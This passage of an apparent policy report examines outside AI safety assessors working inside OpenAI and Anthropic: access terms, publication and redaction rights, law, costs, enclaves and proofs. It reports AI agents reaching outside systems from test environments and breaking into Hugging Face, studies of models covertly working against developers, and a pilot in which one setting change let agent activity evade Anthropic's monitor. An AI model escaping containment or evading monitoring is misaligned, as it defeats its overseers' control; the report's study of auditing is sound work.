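David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Anthropic can work with both METR and Accenture because the Accenture deal is non-exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. In September, Anthropic was already discussing a role for METR that METR would fund itself.

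The six METR staff who entered Anthropic in October use company hardware but are not allowed to see the architecture of its models. They probably do not have the weights, because the sizes of the tables in a weight file reveal much of the architecture. METR was also investigating incidents in which Claude models had reached the systems of outside organisations from test environments. For that work, transcripts and interviews with staff are probably more useful than the weights.

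### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI signed with four outside assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire are research organisations that build tools for understanding AI models. The assessors differ considerably in their tasks, time and access. The table draws on OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, and on press accounts. A dash marks a figure that neither ITPro nor Mother Jones gives.

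| Assessor | People and time | Object of study | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Queries to selected models and training checkpoints |
| METR | – | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling of relevant checkpoints from that run |
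| Transluce | Six weeks | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected public and unreleased models |
| Goodfire | – | Training runs, with the aim of finding and correcting faults | Analysis of internals with Goodfire's own software |

Apollo Research's engagement is the largest whose size has been published. It involves six people working full time for four months, or roughly 500 person-days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face inquiry. They are to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring could detect the reasoning behind it. Outside querying could not settle the third claim, because the evidence is in OpenAI's records of what its models did during internal use.

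Apollo's access covers code, training data, and the results of reinforcement learning runs, in which a model tries tasks and a grading system rewards the better attempts. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will see these rewards alongside the model's reasoning, where it is available. If the grader gave high marks to answers whose reasoning described hiding an error, Apollo could identify both the behaviour and its cause without access to the model's weights.

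METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. It will read records of the model's attempts during training and tests, along with the alerts from OpenAI's monitors. It will also run experiments to bring out behaviour OpenAI may have missed. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. A second, wider assessment of monitoring is agreed only in principle.

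Transluce examines OpenAI's tests rather than the model. It will see the alignment evaluations, their results and the safety documents that rely on them. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce should get deeper access to the tests and learn how the results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire's agreement is the only one of the four mainly about a model's internals. Its researchers will work at OpenAI and use Goodfire's software to monitor training runs. This may come close to the white-box access that, according to Charnock and colleagues, nobody had piloted as of January. Recording the activations from every layer reveals how many layers the model has and how wide they are, so OpenAI must either trust Goodfire with those architectural details or restrict what Goodfire's software can display.

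Goodfire's work probably does not count as an audit, however. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. The newsletter thezvi says it looks much like contract work. The newsletter also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Help with debugging can make a model safer, but it does not give the public an independent judgment of the model.

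### The approved list of employees

Apollo Research may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If someone not on the approved list approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report by the US public broadcaster NPR. Transluce is also limited to researchers approved in advance. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams.

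OpenAI has an ordinary reason for such a list, since an employee who does not know the terms of the engagement might tell an assessor about an unreleased product or a training method. But the list also prevents employees from raising safety concerns in confidence with the outsiders best placed to investigate them. Conversations with staff can also help reviewers understand the evidence. In the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, the reviewers relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the data had been put together.

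A less restrictive rule could protect the same secrets. OpenAI could name the subjects that are off limits, let assessors talk to anyone about the rest, and require them to report only conversations that touched on those subjects. Employees would need training in the rule, which would take more work than drawing up a list.

### The dispute over employee-like access

Many AI safety researchers think the November terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI employees' Slack messages. Assessors could learn from those messages what employees worry about, without relying on what anyone chooses to tell them.

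Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators in the Hugging Face inquiry. He regards the new terms as a quiet retreat from Altman's promise. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in the week he left, he watched outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access, although Altman had already publicly promised far more. The three are in dispute with OpenAI, so their accounts warrant some caution, but they also saw the negotiations first-hand.

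According to thezvi, OpenAI dismissed them for allegedly sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Employees on the approved list may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can request a formal company statement about things they learned informally. In its announcement, quoted by ITPro, OpenAI argued that different investigations need different arrangements, and that only some require sustained on-site work with sensitive systems.

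There is no agreed standard, as Anthropic also says. That does less to justify the gap between the promise and the terms, because Altman's phrase already set a standard, which was what an employee can see. METR had also proposed a more exact version in October. It said outside researchers who run experiments on an unreleased model should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee who studies similar questions. Mother Jones, which quotes this proposal, belongs to an organisation that is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the proposal is METR's own.

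How much the shortfall matters depends on what the assessors are trying to establish. Transluce can judge whether a set of tests is good without reading anyone's messages, and METR can find misbehaviour in a training run from its records. Neither could establish whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments in practice. That requires seeing decisions as people make them, including undocumented ones. Anthropic names this as one of the purposes of embedded evaluation. thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four agreements covers it, and the critics have a strong case on this point.

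Nathan Calvin, who also criticizes the narrow scope, considers the agreements reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treats them as a first step. Transluce's second engagement and METR's second assessment will be early tests of whether it does.

### What the terms leave unclear

OpenAI's general description lists "model checkpoints" among the resources that assessors may receive. The details for METR and Apollo Research mention only sampling and queries, so the term probably means only that assessors can sample from and query the checkpoints. But OpenAI also promises Apollo and Transluce the tools and computing power for independent testing, and METR may run experiments to draw out hidden behaviour. Those phrases could cover fine-tuning a copy of the model or only prompting it. These kinds of access differ greatly in what auditors can find and what someone could steal.

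Goodfire says it has "deep access" to internal models and systems. It is unclear from this description whether its software receives activations from every layer, whether its researchers can alter those activations, or whether any of its staff could copy a weight file.

Fewer practical details are available for the November agreements than for the summer pilot. The accounts by ITPro, Mother Jones, UA.News and NPR do not mention whose computers the assessors will use, whether anyone will accompany them, or who will check their notes at the door. Apollo Research did not announce when its four months would begin.

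OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, though not merely because the information is unfavourable. Almost anything about a frontier model's internals could fall under one of those grounds, and an assessor who has not seen the material can hardly tell whether the stated ground is the real one. Patent courts address this problem by letting a judge inspect the material. The published accounts of OpenAI's terms contain no mention of anyone outside the company who could do the same.

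## Who sets the terms: contracts, publication rights and law

In 2026, outside auditors worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic by invitation, under contracts they had negotiated with the companies. A contract can weaken an audit by limiting what the auditors examine or what they publish. A law can override such terms, as the European Union's AI Act does for its own regulator.

### Scope, time and staff

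OpenAI allows Apollo Research to investigate only agreed claims about specific models over set periods, according to UA.News. Auditors who notice signs of a different fault may therefore have no right to investigate it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a partial check on a developer's power to refuse access. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks at OpenAI. OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A weight review could use the same rule when auditors ask for another checkpoint or a new kind of test.

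Contracts can also allow too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate Astra before its release, but it received four. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

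Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. That is too little time for a supervised weight review unless the developer has already vetted the auditors.

OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Any company would want to check these before giving someone access to its weights. But Transluce's announcement mentions no deadline for the decision and no duty to explain a refusal, while the court template for patent cases includes both.

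Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each assessor. Different tasks need different access, but a common minimum for time, staffing and publication would help readers tell whether an audit was narrow because of its question or because the auditor had little bargaining power.

### Observation and work for rivals

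In October 2026, Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators were discussing two further limits. Company employees might watch evaluators as they worked, and an evaluator working inside one company might not be allowed to work at another at the same time.

A contract can allow security staff in the room with the weights, where they can stop a visitor from photographing a screen, and keep them out of interviews with employees. Employees may not speak openly with an observer present, since few people criticise their employer's safety work in front of a colleague. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, NDTV reports.

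The limit on working for rivals addresses a reasonable fear that someone who studies two companies' training methods could unintentionally pass ideas from one to the other. Its effect depends on whether it applies to individuals or to whole organisations. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), so the six at Anthropic make up more than 12 per cent. If the limit applies only to those six, METR can send other people to OpenAI. If it applied to all of METR, the organisation would have to choose between the two companies and could not compare them.

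OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among the company's protocols. A cool-off period presumably delays an assessor's move to certain other work. Long cool-off periods could discourage good researchers from taking part, because many of the jobs open to them are at AI companies.

### Who pays

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. CNBC reports that Anthropic said publicly that the work was too urgent to wait for a better arrangement, and that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Transluce takes no payment for its work at OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

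OpenAI has offered payment to all its outside assessors, and some decline it. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company promises that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most obvious incentive to please OpenAI, but an assessor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to avoid a harsh report.

METR can afford to refuse fees. It says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which CNBC compares with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Yet METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, similarly told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access.

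Donors or a pooled fund can pay for an audit instead of the developer, but the auditor still needs the developer's permission to enter. As long as developers choose their auditors, an auditor that publishes an unwelcome report risks not being invited back. A contract for several reviews over a fixed number of years would reduce this risk, and a public body that assigned auditors to developers would reduce it further.

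Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fee is unlikely to make it dependent, but a damaging evaluation could hurt the two companies' joint business. When NPR asked Accenture about this potential conflict, the company referred NPR to press releases that did not address it.

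### The October talks over publication

In September, Anthropic's chief executive said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict editorial control because they feared findings could reveal trade secrets. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved past that point.

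Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they publish, but that it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

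The report relies on anonymous sources, but Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI's distinction between redaction and approval depends on how its contracts define confidential information, because a broad definition could let OpenAI remove almost anything.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 contain a very broad definition, which covers the outputs of any model or model version not yet available to the public, and any work the tester produces by using it. Testers also needed written approval before publishing anything. Another excerpt makes the contract's terms confidential, so a tester bound by it could not freely disclose them to readers.

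These terms would be especially restrictive in a weight review. An auditor who fine-tunes a copy of a model creates a version the developer will never release, so everything the auditor learns from that copy could remain confidential. One excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

### The terms that followed

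On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was developing three tiers of access. NDTV reports that evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. SecureBio is in the first tier and METR in the third.

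OpenAI negotiated separate terms with each assessor. The table compares the terms for four engagements. A dash means the published accounts do not describe that term.

| Engagement | Who decides on publication | What the company can remove | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | – | – |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Narrowly defined non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
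| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo Research | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

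Transluce's most restrictive term covers internal-only models. Transluce's staff will study at least one such model but cannot publish any results about it. Unreleased models can still do harm, as when agents broke into Hugging Face, most of them copies of an unreleased research model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in an internal model, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report.

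Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside OpenAI's management would see them. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, which could act on evidence that nobody else is allowed to see. But the committee belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI, so it is less independent than a court or regulator.

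Apollo Research's terms include a separate rule for what OpenAI employees say. Apollo cannot publish information from these discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the system's records or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose this and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

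Such a rule guards against engineers who are mistaken or repeating a rumour, but it makes written records much more important. An auditor should ask for the relevant logs as soon as an employee mentions a problem, while the auditor still has access.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix flaws before findings are published. This delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could use. Security researchers often give companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and a contract for a weight review needs a similar limit so that a developer cannot delay a report by leaving a flaw unfixed.

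### What redactions did to METR's reports

METR regularly discloses whether redactions affected its findings. In October 2025, it compared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, and found the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). For a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR again read the unredacted original and assessed Anthropic's decisions against four criteria, including the scope of the redactions (METR, 2026).

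METR also had private material for its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions a version of the report with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Unlike readers of the public report, METR could judge whether those passages mattered.

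A November 2026 review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was much harder for outsiders to check. It studies how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

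Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is a good argument here because the best evidence of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research is likely to include details of how that research works. Publishing those details could speed up the competition that worries many safety researchers. Anthropic also keeps some information private because malicious actors could use it.

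Evaluators can be targets for attackers too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The risk of theft is a reason to keep confidential evidence on the developer's premises, but a weaker reason to withhold auditors' conclusions from the public.

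The auditors complain mainly that they cannot always show the evidence for their findings. In the November review, METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. Other experts might have read it differently. Readers who are told that evidence is missing know to be careful, but they still can't check the auditors' judgment.

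A person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that what evaluators need to know to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property. That overlap would be large in a weight review. To report a suspicious feature, an auditor might have to name the layer it came from and explain how the model was trained. One solution is to let a second auditor, bound by the same confidentiality terms, examine the full evidence and publish only whether they agree.

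Auditors may also soften a report before anyone redacts it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced them. A public notice about redactions would not reveal this kind of influence, although METR and Redwood disclosed it themselves.

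Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the pilot. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development. A contract could require the developer to answer each main finding in writing before it releases the model. The developer could still reject the auditor's advice, but there would be a record of its reasons.

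### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

Weeks before OpenAI signed with its four assessors, it fired the three safety researchers who later criticised the terms. A spokesperson said the three had violated company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC.

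Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to him, Korbak or outside parties. OpenAI disputed his account and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

The two explanations may describe the same events, because a message to an evaluator can contain sensitive information. Whether the employee committed misconduct depends on what they shared and what the evaluation's terms allowed. OpenAI has not published the messages, so outsiders cannot tell whether it punished a serious breach or an attempt to help an audit.

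The law gives such employees limited protection. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Private evaluators are not among the listed recipients. Federal trade secret law similarly protects people who report suspected crimes in confidence to government officials or lawyers.

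An audit contract could fill the gap by allowing employees to report safety concerns to the evaluators and forbidding retaliation against those who do. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter asking for protection from retaliation, independent control of findings and broad access, Reuters reports.

### What European law can compel

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose AI model without the developer's consent. It can do so if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act. It can also investigate risks on a European scale from the most powerful models, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations, so an outside auditor could gain access to a model this way.

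The Commission can request access through an API or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give its reasons and a deadline. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 does not mention weights or visits to a developer's premises. The phrase "appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to cover a supervised session with the weights, but a developer could argue that a less intrusive test would be enough. Annex VII of the Act explicitly lets the bodies that certify some high-risk AI systems ask for a trained model's parameters if other ways of checking it have failed, and lets them enter the premises where the provider develops and tests the system. A developer could argue that Article 92 does not allow such access because it has no similar wording,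 though that argument might not succeed.

The Commission's powers under Article 92 have applied since 2 August 2026. They give the regulator a way to get access when a developer refuses it. However, Article 92 does not require the Commission or its experts to publish their findings, and the Act requires them to protect trade secrets, including source code.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further on outside evaluators, but it is voluntary. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models. Exceptions apply if, for example, a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the developer searches early but finds no qualified evaluator.

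The Code does not require developers to give evaluators direct access to model weights. For monitoring after release, it lists on-site access as one option, alongside an API, hardware supplied by the developer, and publishing the parameters for download.

### American laws and the White House accord

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on AI auditing. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The policy nonprofit Fathom had proposed the basic idea in 2025, which was that the government would license private bodies to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. CNBC reports that Anthropic supported both bills in August and that OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them.

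California laws signed in September normally take effect on the following 1 January, unless they set another date. A licence or a place on a register can show that an auditor meets the state's conditions, but the auditor would still need a separate right of access to enter a developer's office or open its weight files. Registration could make staff approval fairer, because a developer would have to explain why it had rejected someone the state considered qualified.

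At the federal level, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would give independent verification organisations a central role. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which helped draft it, argues that auditors who depend on large AI companies for revenue may start to approve whatever they see, and that government oversight would counter this. Licensing could help if the government could revoke careless auditors' licences. It would help less if developers still chose which licensed auditor to hire, since they could pick the most lenient one.

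President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, but it creates no legal duty. The one-page document encourages each company to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" but does not say how the reviews should work, Reuters reports. It therefore does not require access to weights or on-site work, and a company could plausibly satisfy it with a remote test lasting a few days.

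The accord has still had some effect. OpenAI linked its November agreements to its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be.

A court may order disclosure sooner in one case. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce relevant records, including those it could withhold from its assessors by contract. Weights would be harder to obtain, because the state would have to show why it needed them to prove its claims.

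## What on-site access costs and when other access does better

A weight review takes money, staff and time from both auditors and developers, even when the auditors have a right to enter. No published account gives the full cost, so any estimate rests on assumptions.

### A budget for one review

Suppose four auditors spend twenty working days on the developer's premises. Two of the developer's staff stay with them, one to supervise and one to answer technical questions. The auditors run sixteen accelerators (AI chips) around the clock for ten days, or 3,840 accelerator-hours.

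| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 80 days at $1,500 | $120,000 |
| Developer's staff | 40 days at $2,000 | $80,000 |
| Preparation | 20 auditor-days, 10 staff-days and 40 hours of lawyers' time at $500 | $70,000 |
| Travel | $10,000 per auditor for flights, hotel and meals | $40,000 |
| Accelerators | 3,840 hours at $3.60 | $13,824 |
| **Total** | | **$323,824** |

The accelerator price is one cloud company's advertised rate for an H200. The other rates are rough guesses that include overheads. The budget leaves out the room and any writing after the visit.

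The auditors' time in the room is the largest cost, at 37 per cent of the total. That time, the developer's staff and the preparation together make up more than four-fifths. The accelerators account for only 4 per cent, and tripling their price would raise the total by less than a tenth. If the auditors charged $500 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for litigation experts, the total would be about $574,000.

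Computing can still become expensive. Retraining all the weights of a model as large as Kimi K2 takes about 120 H200s, and running them for ten days would cost about $104,000. AI assistants could cost even more. METR valued its free use of OpenAI's models at about $400,000, which is more than this whole budget.

A narrow review can be much cheaper. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 pilot in which one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. At the rates above, three weeks of auditor time would cost $22,500. The researcher found that changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, and that activity would probably then escape monitoring.

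### Repeating the review for each release

Full reviews of all six models from a developer that releases six a year would cost about $1.9 million annually. Reusing the contract, the vetting and the inspected software might cut preparation costs from $70,000 to $20,000 per visit after the first, lowering the annual total to about $1.7 million. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts for this reason, and note that much of the developer's work overlaps with what it already does for new employees.

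Shorter visits save more. A five-day check by the same team would cost about $85,000, so two full reviews and four short ones would cost about $940,000. This mix would make sense if most releases were small updates, but auditors would need a way to tell small updates from large ones before choosing the shorter visit.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because developers' systems change too fast for occasional visits to keep up. Four auditors working 220 days a year would cost $1.3 million, not counting travel, computing or the developer's staff.

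### Delay, scarce people and other costs

Delaying a release could cost a developer far more than the review itself. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 million a day, a four-week delay would cost $28 million. The developer can avoid the delay by letting auditors in before training ends, but then they examine a checkpoint that differs from the released model. Reviews could also save money. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" after the Hugging Face break-in, and preventing one such incident could pay for many reviews.

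Auditors work more slowly in the room because they don't have their usual tools. If the work takes 20 per cent longer, the low end of the range Volkov and colleagues mention, the visit lasts four more days and staff time costs about $40,000 more. If it takes twice as long, staff time alone adds $200,000.

More funding cannot quickly fix the shortage of auditors. If five developers each had six full reviews a year, auditors would spend a combined 2,400 days in the rooms, enough to occupy eleven people full time. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has fewer than 50 staff. Charnock and colleagues expect the burden to fall more heavily on evaluators than on developers, because evaluators may have to take people off research and pre-release tests. They think growing demand will eventually bring in more evaluators, which is plausible but won't help with the next few releases.

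On-site access is also easier for auditors who live nearby. Auditors from other countries may need visas, and a foreign regulator has to send staff abroad to examine a model that its own citizens use.

Auditors who stay on site for months rely on their host's staff for explanations, on its computers for results and on its goodwill to be invited back. They may also hope for a job there. As a partial remedy in banking, certain senior US examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Rotating auditors between companies would help too, but it would require more of the few qualified people and lose what they have learned about each company. That knowledge can matter, as METR called the flaw it found at Anthropic "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

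Developers also take on a legal risk. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could likewise order the disclosure of an auditor's notes. Charnock and colleagues worry that voluntary reviews could therefore penalise the companies that agree to them.

### Remote interfaces to internal signals

A remote research interface like the one Casper and colleagues proposed removes the need for travel and most of the supervision. It takes engineering work to build, but many auditors can share it.

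The main danger is a stolen login, because an attacker could use it from anywhere. A developer can restrict the interface to fewer signals, but then the auditors can do less.

Remote access also works poorly for some audits. A developer would have to build a copy of its internal systems and keep it up to date so that outsiders could test its agent monitoring remotely, and the auditors would struggle to tell whether the copy was accurate.

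*Frontier AI Auditing* described outside access to model internals in January 2026 as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave lets auditors and developers combine their secrets on one machine without showing them to each other. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial of this approach with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) gives the technical details. Before sending anything in, each side checks the enclave's signed report on its software. The check uses a fresh random number, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The enclave runs only code that both sides have approved, and it shuts down after releasing the agreed results.

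Either side can redact parts of its own code if software confirms that those parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data outside.

AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested Gemini with questions that no model had ever processed. The questions came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute separately used its own questions about harmful content. Both sides can use the enclave through ordinary programming sessions, so nobody has to travel.

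*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states without qualification that the evaluator cannot see the weights and Google cannot see the questions. The technical report supports a weaker claim. AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect, because replacing all of Google's proprietary code with open code would have taken too much work. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

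The machine was also in Google's cloud. An enclave is meant to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that users must trust the cloud company to protect the hardware from physical attack. Here the cloud company was also the company under evaluation. A machine in another firm's data centre would protect evaluators better, but Google would then have to trust that firm with its weights.

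The trial was still an advance on one in 2024, in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only public material, namely GPT-2 (a small and long outdated model) and five rows of biology questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the 2024 evaluation ran in under two hours once everything was in the enclave. Google describes Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as "frontier-class", but that is generous for a model that ran on a single H100. Trask and colleagues leave the clusters needed for trillion-parameter models to later work.

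Legal agreements and code review are reportedly the main bottleneck, ahead of computing. An enclave therefore saves the auditors' hotel bills and the supervisor's time, but doesn't reduce the preparation much.

The Google trial covered only the model's answers. In *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, the think tank Pour Demain proposes extending the method to a model's internals by running the model in an enclave, behind a standard interface and a controlled exit for results. The paper describes three setups that spread trust differently between the parties. It calls the enclave technology ready for production but says the interface still has to be built and tested.

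The claim that enclave technology is "ready for production" is debatable. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, considers the technology very difficult to use securely. It found a lack of mature software for verifying what an enclave is running before giving it secrets. A frontier developer or a large cloud company may have the expertise to manage this, but a small evaluator probably does not.

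Speed is a smaller problem. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports measurements from Pour Demain's work on Tinfoil's platform, where reading the activations of GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, took roughly a third longer inside an enclave than outside. Tinfoil sells the platform, so an independent test would be welcome. Even a 38 per cent increase in accelerator time, though, would add only about $5,000 to the budget above.

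### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights *W*. When it returns an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, it attaches a proof that *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*), where *F* is the model's computation and *r* is the random seed for choosing words. Anyone can check the proof without the weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights.

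The cost of proving a model's computation has fallen far enough for audits. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved every step of a 32-billion-parameter open model's computation on one chip. Proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents, so 10,000 such sequences would cost $640. *Beyond Training* (2026) had judged in September that proofs for frontier models cost orders of magnitude too much to be commercially viable, and found that none of the four vendors it studied offered them. Sable's proofs still take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. That is a heavy burden for a service with millions of users, but not for an auditor who needs a few thousand answers.

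Sable does not hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would be enough to leak a closed model. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, and Solberg reports that it has proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400.7 billion parameters. By default, though, each proof covers only one token. A successor, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), is designed for commercial services. It stores an encoded copy of the weights at about 32 bytes per parameter, which would be nearly 34 terabytes for Kimi K2.

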